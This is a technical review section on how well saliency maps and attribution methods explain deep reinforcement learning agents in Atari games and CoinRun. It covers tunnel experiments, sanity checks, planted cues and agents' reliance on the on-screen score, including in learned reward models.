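Saliency is only indirect evidence of what an agent aims at. In *ToyBox*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) had already tested the behaviour directly on two agents trained with PPO. For each brick in the wall, they removed every other brick in its column, which left a tunnel that was complete except for that brick. They then let the agent play 30 trials per brick and counted the steps until the brick was gone. An agent that seeks out tunnels should remove the last brick quickly in any column.

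The median time ranged from 17 steps to 400. The agents hit the ball to about the same places however the bricks were arranged, and each was good at only one tunnel. An agent trained for 10 million steps favoured the right side of the screen, and one trained for 50 million favoured the centre column. Foley and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the agents exploit tunnels in general. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Toybox*, report a similar pattern for a PPO agent, which cleared a column in the centre very quickly, the column beside it a little more slowly, and most other bricks at about the same slow pace.

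The agent trained for 50 million steps was a strong player, averaging 777 points out of a possible 864. It also had flexible control of the paddle and could return balls launched at most angles, including angles it may never have met in training. But it didn't use that control to reach whichever brick would open a tunnel, and its high score came from a routine that worked on the standard wall.

None of these agents was a DQN. The DQN that Zahavy and colleagues mapped dug its tunnel on the left, and its predicted value rose as the tunnel neared completion. Either a general preference for tunnels or a habit tied to the left side could explain this. A researcher could test which by moving the tunnel while the ball is falling and checking whether the Q-values for moving the paddle left and right swap order.

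### Enemy distance in *Amidar*

In *Amidar*, five enemies patrol a grid. While watching saliency videos of the game, Atrey and colleagues noticed that enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. This suggests that the agent has learned to recognize nearby enemies and avoid them. To check the impression, they measured each enemy's distance from the player and its object saliency over 1,000 frames of an A2C agent's play. They then intervened by moving enemies closer to the player or further away. The table gives the correlation between distance and saliency, which should be clearly negative if nearby enemies are more salient.

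| Enemy | Observed during play | After moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.036 | -0.001 |
| 2 | -0.298 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.119 | -0.022 |
| 4 | -0.275 | -0.028 |
| 5 | 0.047 | -0.063 |

The correlation of -0.298 reported for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for -0.0298. Over 1,000 frames, the reported p-value of 0.35 fits the smaller correlation almost exactly but doesn't fit the larger one. If it is a misprint, enemy 4 is the only enemy with a noticeable correlation in the expected direction, and that correlation disappeared when the researchers moved the enemy themselves.

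The blur saliency results are less clear-cut than the paper's main text suggests. During play, all five enemies were more salient when they were closer, with correlations between -0.19 and -0.32. These correlations are weak but far too consistent to be chance. After the interventions, only enemy 1 still had a significant correlation in the expected direction, at -0.126. People watching the blur maps may therefore have seen a real pattern, but distance itself explained little of it. Something else that changes during play, such as where on the board the player tends to meet enemies, could have produced it.

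The interventions also had limited power. For most enemies, the reported p-values for object saliency imply only about 110 to 150 measurements, too few to rule out a weak effect for any one enemy. For gradient saliency, the paper lists a correlation of 0 with a p-value of 0 for every enemy, which is impossible, so these figures provide no evidence.

An agent can avoid enemies without responding to their distance if it has learned where they will be. *Amidar*'s enemies appear to follow fixed loops, so an agent can memorize a safe route. Tosch and colleagues tested this by changing how the enemies moved, such as by making them turn at random or chase the player. An A2C agent did surprisingly well when the enemies started close to it, but only because it used a button that lets the player jump past them. Without the button, it died quickly unless the enemies kept to the paths it had trained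 on. Tosch and colleagues concluded that such agents may have memorized the enemies' paths instead of learning to avoid enemies.

### From a bright patch to a testable claim

Atrey and colleagues also examined how other researchers had used saliency maps. In 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods, they found 46 claims about agents, all from 11 of the papers and nearly all about Atari games. Every claim treated the salient areas as what the agent was focusing on. Forty also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

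Two of those three were Annasamy and Sycara's tests with the extra pellet and the upside-down formation, described earlier. The third checked a claim about *Seaquest* by running the agent several more times. Gradient maps were the most common type, and none of the 21 claims based on them was tested. Atrey and colleagues included only papers that used maps to interpret agents, so the figures describe common practice in such papers up to 2019. They don't show how many of the claims were false.

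Some of the claims would be hard to test at all. Zahavy and colleagues, for example, wrote that their *Seaquest* agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong. They recommend stating claims in a fixed form:

> {Concept} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}.

For the tunnel, the concept is the bricks, the representation is of a partly finished tunnel, and the behaviour is moving the paddle so that the ball goes towards it. The arrow stands for the hypothesis under test. Specifying all three parts lets us predict what should happen if the game changes, which we can't do from the claim that "the agent focuses on the tunnel" alone. The agent should send the ball towards a new tunnel, and the bricks around that tunnel should be salient.

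Testing such a claim requires changing the game without changing the concept. Atrey and colleagues call this a semantics-preserving intervention. Mirroring the wall is an example, because a mirrored tunnel is still a tunnel. They contrast it with distortions, which alter the pixels but not the state of the game, and with "fat-hand" interventions, which accidentally alter other things that matter. For example, moving the player may also change its distance from every enemy.

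Blurring one patch of a *Breakout* screen produces an image that never occurs in the game, so the network never trained on such images, and training did not determine its output for them. A large change in the output may be a response to the unfamiliar image rather than to the loss of information about the ball. Painting over an object can be less artificial. Erasing a pellet in *Ms. Pac-Man* leaves a screen that could occur in normal play, since Pac-Man eats pellets, but erasing Pac-Man does not.

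Changing the game's state avoids impossible screens, although it can still produce unfamiliar ones. A mirrored wall obeys the rules of *Breakout*, but an agent that always digs on the same side may never have seen one. Mirroring the wall is a fair test of a claim about tunnels in general, because a general skill should carry over to a new position. It is a less fair test of what the network does with the screens it normally sees.

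### What the maps are useful for

Saliency maps are easy to make, and they can point to problems that a researcher would not have thought to look for. Greydanus and colleagues used them on *Ms. Pac-Man* agents that played badly. The maps highlighted the corridors that Pac-Man had cleared but not the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that being caught by a ghost carried no penalty. The agents therefore had little direct incentive to learn about ghosts. The researchers got this idea from the maps but tested it against separate evidence, the reward records, which could have contradicted it.

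Atrey and colleagues call this exploratory use, in which researchers form a hypothesis from the map and test it by other means. In explanatory use, the map itself is the evidence for why an agent acts as it does. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps only for exploration. A third case study, on the score display in *Amidar* (covered in a later section), led them to the same view.

Studies of whether saliency maps help people have had mixed results. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two *Breakout* agents, one of which relied on planted pixels that indicated the right move. After watching the plain videos, 48 percent of the students thought this agent had the more robust strategy, and 35 percent chose the other one. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 26 percent chose the agent that relied on the pixels, and 58 percent chose the other. The maps probably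 caused most of this shift, but no comparison group watched the plain videos twice.

Predicting what an agent will do next is harder. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people short clips of *Ms. Pac-Man*, followed by either screenshots or object saliency maps, and asked them to predict Pac-Man's next move. The group with maps was right 58.0 percent of the time and the group with screenshots 56.5 percent, not a significant difference. In one clip, most people with screenshots expected Pac-Man to go for a cherry, while most people with maps correctly predicted it would continue towards some pellets. In another clip, the group with screenshots did better.

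Puri and colleagues gave chess puzzles to 40 fairly strong players. They solved 57 percent of them without a map, 72 percent with a SARFA map, 41 percent with maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method, and 25 percent with maps made by Iyer and colleagues' method. (Puri and colleagues describe the last result as slightly better than no map, which contradicts their own figures.) A misleading map can therefore be worse than none. But the puzzles tested whether a map highlights the pieces a person needs to notice, and a map could do that without reflecting how the engine chose its move.

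The researchers who developed these methods differ in how much they claim for them. Greydanus and colleagues say that their maps give significant insight into an agent's decisions and can reveal when it earns reward for the wrong reasons, but they add that satisfying explanations will need "not one, but many techniques". Iyer and colleagues present object saliency as a way to help people form explanations. Sundar calls it a simple and effective tool for finding out why a network chose an action, but accepts that a full explanation would ideally require an agent that learns causal models of its world.

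Later work still distinguishes between exploring and explaining. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency maps as mainly an exploratory tool in this field and tries to make them more systematic by measuring how an agent's attention patterns develop. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) cite the tunnel experiment to support the more basic objection that nobody has an independent record of why a trained network produced its output, so a map can look convincing and still be wrong.

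## Saliency and attribution checked against known answers

Researchers have checked saliency maps by building cases where they know, or can work out, what a network relies on. They have planted cues on the screen, scrambled a network's weights and removed features from a working agent. The maps were good at revealing a visible cue that the experimenters already knew about, but less good at showing everything a network uses. Nobody seems to have measured how often saliency maps reveal a planted cue in a DQN.

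### Hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame. The brightest pixel marked the action an expert agent was most likely to choose. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices, which an agent could do by reading the hint and ignoring the game. Control agents had the same training, but their hint pixels had random values, so they had to learn from the game itself.

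After three million frames, agents of both kinds scored at or above the human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. Blur maps showed a clear difference between the two kinds in all three games.

The 31 students who judged the *Breakout* agents' robustness in the previous section also said what they thought each agent mainly used. For the agent that read the hints, 68 percent named the ball when they had no maps, and 68 percent named the hint pixels once they had them. About a third still missed the cue with maps, partly because the maps highlighted both the hints and the ball in some frames.

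Greydanus and colleagues' test was easy because the hints were always in the same place and contained everything the agents needed to know. The agents also learned by imitation instead of from rewards, so the result is weak evidence about value estimates. Greydanus and colleagues inferred from the training setup that the agents relied on the hints, but don't report changing the hints afterwards to see whether the agents followed them.

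People can also detect a flawed agent by looking at altered screens on which it would act differently. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained a network to generate such screens while changing the original as little as possible. In one *Space Invaders* example, removing an enemy changed the agent's action from moving left and shooting to moving right. People without machine-learning expertise identified a flawed agent more effectively with these images than with similar real screens or no explanation.

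### Scrambling the learned weights

If a saliency map stays the same when a network loses everything it has learned, the map can't explain what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in two tests on image classifiers. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the top down, and made a new map at each step. In the second, they trained one network on shuffled labels and another on the correct labels, then compared their maps.

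A model that takes two pixels as input and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has the gradient map $(w_1, w_2)$, which changes whenever the weights do. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, which gives $(w_1x_1, w_2x_2)$. If the first pixel is white ($x_1 = 1$) and the second is black ($x_2 = 0$), this map is $(w_1, 0)$. The white pixel gets all the saliency for almost any weights, so the map mostly shows what the picture looks like.

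The methods performed very differently:

- **Passed:** Plain gradients and GradCAM, which measures importance at the last convolutional layer, both changed substantially.
- **Failed:** Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, hardly changed. Neither did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network at all.
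- **Mixed:** Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients (explained below) lost the correct signs almost immediately, but a bird's outline stayed visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers.

Whether a saliency method fails a sanity check depends partly on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the correct object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. A method that fails the original check can therefore still find a known cue when the image also contains a clear alternative to it.

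### The same check on DQNs

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran the randomization check on DQNs trained on *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Space Invaders*, *Frostbite* and *Breakout*. They compared the blur method and SARFA with three methods from image classification. Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square patch at a time. RISE hides many random areas at once and averages the results. LIME removes combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the changes in output.

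On 1,000 screens from each game, most maps changed substantially as the researchers randomized the network. LIME scored badly on one of three similarity measures, probably because it divides a given screen into the same regions every time, so its maps share the same edges. The more serious exception was the blur method, whose maps changed little when the researchers randomized only the output layer, which determines which action has the highest Q-value.

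Adding up the squared changes in every output caused the problem. Suppose blurring patch A changes two hidden units by (2, 0), and blurring patch B changes them by (0, 1). The first unit feeds only the output for "left" and the second only the output for "fire", each with a weight of 1. The blur saliency is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^2 = 2$ for A and $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1^2 = 0.5$ for B. If we swap the output weights, so that the first unit feeds "fire" and the second feeds "left", both saliencies stay the same. But a map of "left" alone changes, because A's effect falls from 2 to 0 and B's rises from 0 to 1. When Huber and colleagues measured only the chosen action, the maps became much more sensitive to the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference.

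Passing this check shows only that a method's maps depend on the network. To test whether the maps ranked pixels correctly, Huber and colleagues started from a fully altered screen and restored about 1.2 percent of its pixels at a time, the most salient first. If a map ranks the pixels correctly, the network's output for the agent's original action should recover quickly, giving the map a high score. The table shows average scores for *Ms. Pac-Man*, with the altered pixels replaced by either black or random noise.

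| Type of map | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | -0.52 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | -0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | -0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | -0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | -0.22 |

On black screens, Occlusion Sensitivity was best at finding pixels that mattered for the Q-value, and SARFA was best for the advantage. On noisy screens, both did worse than a random map. When the researchers made the maps with grey patches or noise instead of black, the scores on noisy screens improved, but those on black screens fell to about the level of random maps. Even with settings tuned on this same test, the methods' scores varied widely between screens.

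These results suggest that a saliency map shows how a DQN responds to one kind of damage to its input, and that a map that accurately shows what affects the state value can be a poor guide to what affects the choice between actions. For example, the other methods regularly highlighted the score display, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected did.

### Blinding a CoinRun agent

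Editing a network tests a feature's label more directly, because deleting the feature should cause the failures that the label predicts. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding RL Vision* with a PPO agent trained on *CoinRun*, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent has to avoid buzzsaws and moving enemies, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the end. Its critic therefore estimates the discounted probability of finishing the level.

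They first divided the critic's estimate among the activations of a hidden layer. This is called attribution, and they used integrated gradients:

$$\text{attribution} = A \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A)\, d\alpha$$

Here $A$ is the layer's activations and $F$ is the rest of the network, which computes the value from them. The method raises the activations from zero to their actual level and adds up their effects along the way, so the attributions sum to $F(A) - F(0)$. Unlike a plain gradient, it would credit the ball in the previous section's example with the full point it added to the Q-value.

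Hilton and colleagues grouped the attributions into a few features and labelled each by looking at the image patches that activated it most. To blind the agent to a feature, they changed the next layer's weights so that the feature's direction in the activations had no effect on that layer. They then tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause.

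| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits mostly caused the expected failures. Blinding the agent to enemies moving left also led to more collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

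The last row shows how the agent would perform if it were completely blind to buzzsaws. Invisible buzzsaws added 31.8 percentage points to the failure rate, and the edit added 12.4, or 39 percent as much. Hilton and colleagues tried repeating the edit, but couldn't raise this figure above about 50 percent without damaging the agent's other abilities. The network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws that their attribution missed.

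The failure rates are better evidence about the labels than about the value attributions. The actor and critic share the edited layer, but only the actor controls play, so the collisions show that the actor used the buzzsaw feature. Comparing the critic's estimates before and after the edit would test the value attributions more directly.

Attribution also helped to explain mistakes in the value estimate. The estimate once jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step, and attribution showed that the cause was a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which had activated the coin feature. At another point, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent when the crouching agent itself activated the buzzsaw feature. These false detections occurred in the network itself, and the attribution map seems to have shown them correctly.

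In other cases the sign of an attribution was surprising, such as a buzzsaw that received both positive and negative attribution at neighbouring positions. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlated features are responsible. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both produce the same forecast, but in the second case the wall's negative attribution would reflect the network's arithmetic correctly while misleadingly suggesting that the wall is bad for the agent.

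The method may work less well on a standard Atari DQN, because interpretable features seemed to depend on varied training, and standard Atari games have much less variety than *CoinRun*. When two researchers judged the same features in an agent trained on 100 levels, one found 52.5 percent interpretable and the other 8.75 percent. For an agent trained on 100,000 levels, the figures were 91 and 70 percent.

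### Recoloured bricks and an unrewarded ball

Researchers can also test a saliency map by using it to predict what will make an agent fail. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports such a test on DQNs. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output backwards, dividing it among the units of each layer until it reaches the pixels. They added up the relevance of each object's pixels and called the object's share of the total "attention". They tracked these shares through training for ten agents of each of four types: DQN, QR-DQN (a variant that predicts a range of possible returns), A2C and PPO.

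In *Breakout*, all four types of agent first shifted attention from the bricks and score display to the ball and paddle, before their scores had improved much. The DQN and QR-DQN agents later shifted their attention back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60 percent of it, compared with about 20 percent for A2C and PPO. The researchers partly attribute this difference to experience replay.

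When they then recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The maps had therefore correctly shown which agents depended on the bricks' appearance. Three other saliency methods also showed the DQNs relying heavily on bricks.

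The percentages don't measure how much an agent would lose, since 20 percent of attention corresponded to no measurable loss. The test also doesn't show what the DQNs used the bricks for. A new colour could disrupt either a network that treats bricks as targets or one that merely expects a certain brightness in that part of the screen.

Knowing what an agent is rewarded for isn't enough to know what it relies on. In a custom version of *Pong*, researchers added a second ball that never earned any reward, and saliency maps of A2C agents still highlighted it to some extent. Trials where an agent could reach only one of the two balls confirmed that the unrewarded ball influenced its behavior, since it usually went for the rewarded ball but sometimes for the other.

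### Human gaze as a reference

*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared blur maps for PPO agents on six Atari games with a model's predictions of where expert players look. The average correlation was 0.17 for untrained networks and 0.32 for trained ones, and it rose along with the agents' scores. The maps therefore changed as the agents learned, but more than half of the final correlation was present before training.

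Guo and colleagues made a more useful check by varying the discount factor, which changes which features should affect an agent's decisions. In *Breakout*, the saliency map centred on the ball for an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ and on the number of lives left for one with $\gamma = 0.9999$. This fits the longer horizon, since losing a life may not end the game until much later.

Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, used human eye-tracking data as the ground truth for saliency maps built into PPO agents. But people and networks may use different cues. For the agent that read hint pixels, a map that wrongly highlighted the ball would match human gaze better than an accurate map would. Gaze also doesn't capture everything people use, as Guo and colleagues point out, because players can keep an object in mind without looking at it.

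### A console with known wiring

A more ambitious approach is to apply explanation methods to a complex system whose workings are fully documented. In June 2026, Maier and colleagues published two versions of the Atari 2600 console that allow gradients to pass through the machine. A real console works in discrete steps, which have no useful gradient, so these versions compute the exact result of each step but use the gradient of a smooth approximation to it. Both exactly reproduced the memory and pixels of a reference emulator on all 64 games.

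Maier and colleagues tried this on *Space Invaders*, where the joystick moves a cannon left and right. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero everywhere, because the cannon's position is a whole number of columns. A map based on it would wrongly show the joystick having no effect. After they smoothed the position, all the gradient for pressing right fell on the cannon. Working backwards from a movement to the right gave +35.7 for pressing right, -35.7 for pressing left and zero for up and down, which is the correct pattern.

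They describe the console as a foundation and not yet a benchmark, and they studied no trained agent. The known mapping from the console's inputs and memory to pixels could help to check which game variable a highlighted pixel depends on, but the step from pixels to a DQN's Q-values would still need its own test.

### Missed cues and false cues

The available figures don't establish a general success rate. The blur maps exposed the hint pixels in all three games, but a third of the students who saw the maps didn't name those pixels. In *CoinRun*, deleting the feature that attribution had found caused 39 percent as many failures as complete blindness would have. Measuring a success rate for DQNs would require training many of them with different planted cues, along with control agents for which those cues aren't useful.

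The experimenters also usually knew what they were looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, removed this advantage in tests on image classifiers with planted cues. The explanation methods they tried were ineffective when the user didn't know the cue in advance, especially if the cue wasn't a visible object, such as a blurred background. They also found cases where attribution maps suggested that a model relied on a planted cue when it did not.

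*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some methods may detect unknown cues. It compares explanations of models that rely on a planted cue with explanations of models that don't. Greydanus and colleagues made a similar comparison using their control agents. An ordinary DQN has no such control. To train one, researchers would have to remove the cue from the game, so they would already need to suspect what the cue is.

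## The score display in Atari games

Most Atari games show the player's score, so an agent that receives the whole screen also receives a running count of its past rewards. A correct Q-value excludes those rewards, but the count can still help predict future reward because it correlates with progress through the game. Saliency maps have highlighted the score display in several kinds of agent, including DQNs, and an experiment on *Amidar* showed that an A2C agent's play depended on the display. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on a DQN.

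### Saliency on the digits

Some of the earliest evidence comes from gradient maps that Wang and colleagues made of their dueling network in *Enduro*. The value stream was sensitive to the score, while the advantage stream was sensitive mainly to cars directly ahead, and to very little when the road was clear. Since only the advantages affect the choice of action, the maps suggest that this network used the score to predict reward but not to choose actions.

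Zahavy and colleagues mapped how the value estimates of ordinary DQNs respond to each pixel in several games, and found gradients on the score digits. They concluded that the networks base their estimates on these pixels. A gradient shows that slightly brighter digits would change the estimate, but not that the network can tell a 3 from an 8, or how much a different score would change it.

Other maps give conflicting evidence on whether the score affects the choice of action. Huber and colleagues' maps of DQNs, covered in the previous section, often highlighted the display, but the SARFA maps they inspected did not. SARFA measures effects on the choice of action. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) reports that a standard feedforward agent's policy was sensitive to the score and the area just in front of the player. That work used the blur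 method, which also counts changes that affect every action equally, so the score may not have influenced what the agent did.

### *Breakout*'s second wall

Zahavy and colleagues looked at the score because the best *Breakout* agents at the time scored around 450 points, roughly what one wall of bricks is worth, even though a player who clears the wall gets a second one. Only the score distinguishes the new screen from the first. The researchers suggested that a network that overfits to the score pixels may fail to apply what it learned on the first wall to the second.

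One source gives the maximum score in Breakout as 896. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives 864, or 432 per wall, and reports A3C agents that reached that score.

Suppose a network has learned on the first wall that a high score means few bricks remain. When the second wall appears, the display shows 432, so the network predicts little reward even though the wall is full. This would be a large error in the state value, but if the display lowers every Q-value by the same amount, the greedy action stays the same and the agent should play the second wall just as well as the first. The hypothesis explains poor play only if the score also changes the ranking of the actions. The maps show gradients of the value estimate, so they can't show whether the ranking changes.

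Another, simpler problem may be that the agents seldom finished the first wall. Wang and colleagues list average *Breakout* scores between 345 and 419 for DQN and four later variants. The DQN that Zahavy and colleagues studied often got stuck when only a few bricks remained. An agent that does this would stop just short of 432 points whether or not it used the score.

Later results also make a strong dependence on the score less likely. The PPO agent in the tunnel experiment averaged 777 points, so it usually cleared the first wall and much of the second. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, discussed in the previous section, reports that recolouring pixels in the *Breakout* score display had no measurable effect on DQNs, although recolouring doesn't change the number displayed. A direct test would reset the display to zero when the second wall appears.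 If the score causes the trouble, the agent should then play the second wall as it played the first.

### Changing the number in *Amidar*

Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in *Amidar* after noticing that it was often as salient as the yellow figure the agent controls. They considered two explanations for its salience. The agent might have learned to associate a rising score with higher reward, or it might use the score to look up its next move, which could work because *Amidar* has no randomness.

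They let an A2C agent play in ToyBox, the set of rewritten games from the tunnel experiment, and altered the displayed score in four ways:

- **Reset:** They set it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- **Random:** They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- **Fixed:** They chose a number from 0 to 200 and kept it for the whole game.
- **Decremented:** They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 points at every step.

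Averaged over 50 samples, the changes reduced the agent's reward in the first 1,000 steps by different amounts, usually because the agent died early. The saliency of the display changed over time in almost the same way as in normal play.

The board, the enemies and the rules were the same in every condition, so if the display didn't affect the agent's actions, the agent should have collected about as much reward as before. The loss of reward is therefore good evidence that its actions depended on the display. A map of the value estimate can't establish this. The experiment doesn't test the critic, because the critic's estimates play no part in choosing actions after training.

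Some of the loss may have come from unfamiliar images rather than from the meaning of the number. The agent never saw its score jump from 140 to 0 during training, and such a jump could disturb a network that doesn't use the score in normal play. Holding the number fixed avoids these jumps, but it still produces combinations of score and board that don't occur in the game.

Saliency stayed the same while reward fell because object saliency compares a screen with the score display to one without it, whereas the experiment compared one displayed number with another. The table shows a hypothetical agent at a junction where the true score is 140 and an enemy is on the right.

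| Display | Output for "up" | Output for "right" | Preferred action | Saliency of display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted over | 1.0 | 0.9 | Up | |
| 140 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Up | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | Right | 1.0 |

Painting over the display lowers the output for the preferred action by 1.0 in both cases, so the saliency is the same, even though the agent survives with one number and dies with the other. A single wrong turn can make the agent lose all the reward it would have earned later, and a saliency map of one screen doesn't show that loss.

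Atrey and colleagues compared how much each change affected reward with how much it affected saliency. The correlations were between 0.041 and 0.274, and only one was statistically significant. They were this weak even though the researchers counted saliency as zero after the agent died, which should have made reward and saliency fall together. Gradient and blur maps showed similar trends.

### What a score can indicate

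The *Amidar* experiment shows that the agent depended on the score display, but it does not show what the agent used the display for. A score can provide at least four kinds of information, and altering the number should have a different effect depending on which kind the agent used.

| What the score indicates | Expected effect of altering it |
|---|---|
| Progress through the game | A higher number lowers the predicted value of every action by a similar amount, so the agent's moves mostly stay the same |
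| Position in a memorized sequence | The agent makes moves that suit the displayed number and not the current board |
| Which screen the agent is on | Nothing happens until the number crosses the total for the first screen |
| Reward just received | A sudden jump has the same effect as scoring, and a frozen display removes the signal, whatever number it shows |

A *Breakout* score of 400 means that the wall is nearly empty, so a network could estimate the remaining reward from the score without locating any bricks. A timer can be useful for a similar reason, as the next section describes for *Sonic*.

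Tosch and colleagues observed that the enemies in *Amidar* move in fixed loops. An agent that takes the same route in every game therefore has the same score at the same point each time, with the enemies in the same places. Its network can then use a few digits of the score to identify how far the game has progressed, instead of locating the player and five enemies.

**Which screen.** This is the use that Zahavy and colleagues had in mind for *Breakout*. It matters only in games that repeat a screen.

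The input includes the last four frames, so a network can detect that the score has just changed, which means the agent has just received a reward. In *Breakout*, a new point means the ball has hit a brick and is probably on its way down, so the next point is some time away.

The *Amidar* results don't clearly favour one of these explanations. If the agent had looked up its next move from the exact score, a fixed score should have been about as harmful as a random one, since both are almost always wrong. But Atrey and colleagues single out the unordered scores (reset and random) as the ones that made the agent play worse. This fits an agent that responds to recent changes in the score, or one that is disturbed by unfamiliar jumps.

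Replacing the displayed score with one from another moment in the agent's own games would distinguish the first two uses. Suppose the agent normally turns left at one junction, where the score is 90, and goes up at a second, where it is 140. If the display is changed to 90 at the second junction and the agent turns left, it is using the score as an index. If it still goes up but its critic predicts more reward, the critic is using the score to measure progress.

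### Reward models for *Seaquest* and *Breakout*

The clearest example of a network that uses the on-screen score to detect reward is a reward model, which predicts the reward for a single step. Researchers use reward models to train agents when they can't write down the reward themselves. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used an expert agent's play in two Atari games to train reward models to output 1 when the agent scored and 0 otherwise.

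Blur maps showed that the *Breakout* model was mostly sensitive to the ball, and the *Seaquest* model to the score display. In *Seaquest*, the new score appears on the same screen as the reward, so the model only has to detect that the digits have changed. In *Breakout*, the score display updates one step late, so the model has to use something else, such as the ball moving towards a nearby brick.

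Michaud and colleagues checked this by removing the score display without retraining the models. The *Breakout* model's predictions stayed correct, but the *Seaquest* model's became very noisy. A one-step difference in when the digits change determined whether the model learned about the game or the score display.

A DQN can't use the display in quite this way. The reward model receives the screen that follows an action, and in *Seaquest* that screen already shows the new points. A DQN has to predict the reward from the screen before the action, when the display shows only earlier points. The score can therefore help a DQN only if past reward helps predict future reward.

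Michaud and colleagues then trained PPO agents for 10 million steps, some on the game's true reward and others on the output of reward models trained with the score display visible. The table shows each agent's return, measured with the true reward.

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on reward model |
|---|---|---|
| *Breakout*, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| *Breakout*, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
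| *Seaquest*, score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| *Seaquest*, score removed | 934 | 540 |

Removing the score display took away the *Seaquest* model's main cue, but the return of the agent trained on that model fell by only 24 percent, to 540 points. That is far better than random play, which scores about 68 according to Wang and colleagues. The noisy reward must have kept enough of the right pattern to train a policy.

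The column for the true reward is more relevant to value networks. Removing the display doesn't change the true reward, but returns fell by 28 percent in *Breakout* and 47 percent in *Seaquest*. The actor or the critic may have learned better with a visible score. The difference could also be due to chance, because Michaud and colleagues give no error bars and reinforcement learning results often vary widely between training runs. Their experiment is still the closest available comparison of agents trained with and without the display.

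A reward model can also output badly wrong rewards and still lead to good behaviour. Michaud and colleagues rewarded an agent in a small grid world for reaching a goal block, which the agent covered when it arrived. The reward model learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if not. When they removed the goal from the picture, the model's output was close to 1, as if the agent had just arrived.

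Michaud and colleagues then created a version with two goals, so that one was always visible. The model's output was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. Reaching a goal was still the best available outcome, and agents trained on this output did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. As with Q-values, an error that leaves the ranking unchanged may do no harm. They point out that the same model would fail badly in a world with an object that deletes the goals, because an agent trained on the model's output would head for that object.

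### Hiding the score in reward learning

Researchers who train reward models hid the score before Michaud and colleagues recommended it. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes agents that learned from people's comparisons of short clips. The researchers covered the score with a black background in all seven of their Atari games because a model could otherwise easily infer the reward from it. They also covered the count of enemy ships in *BeamRider* and the speedometer in *Enduro*. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) also describes hiding the score.

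*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) describes reward models trained on demonstrations ranked from worse to better. A model could do well at this by counting the digits in the score, since better play leads to longer numbers. The researchers hid the score and the number of lives in every game, along with the part of the *Enduro* dashboard that shows the car's position in the race.

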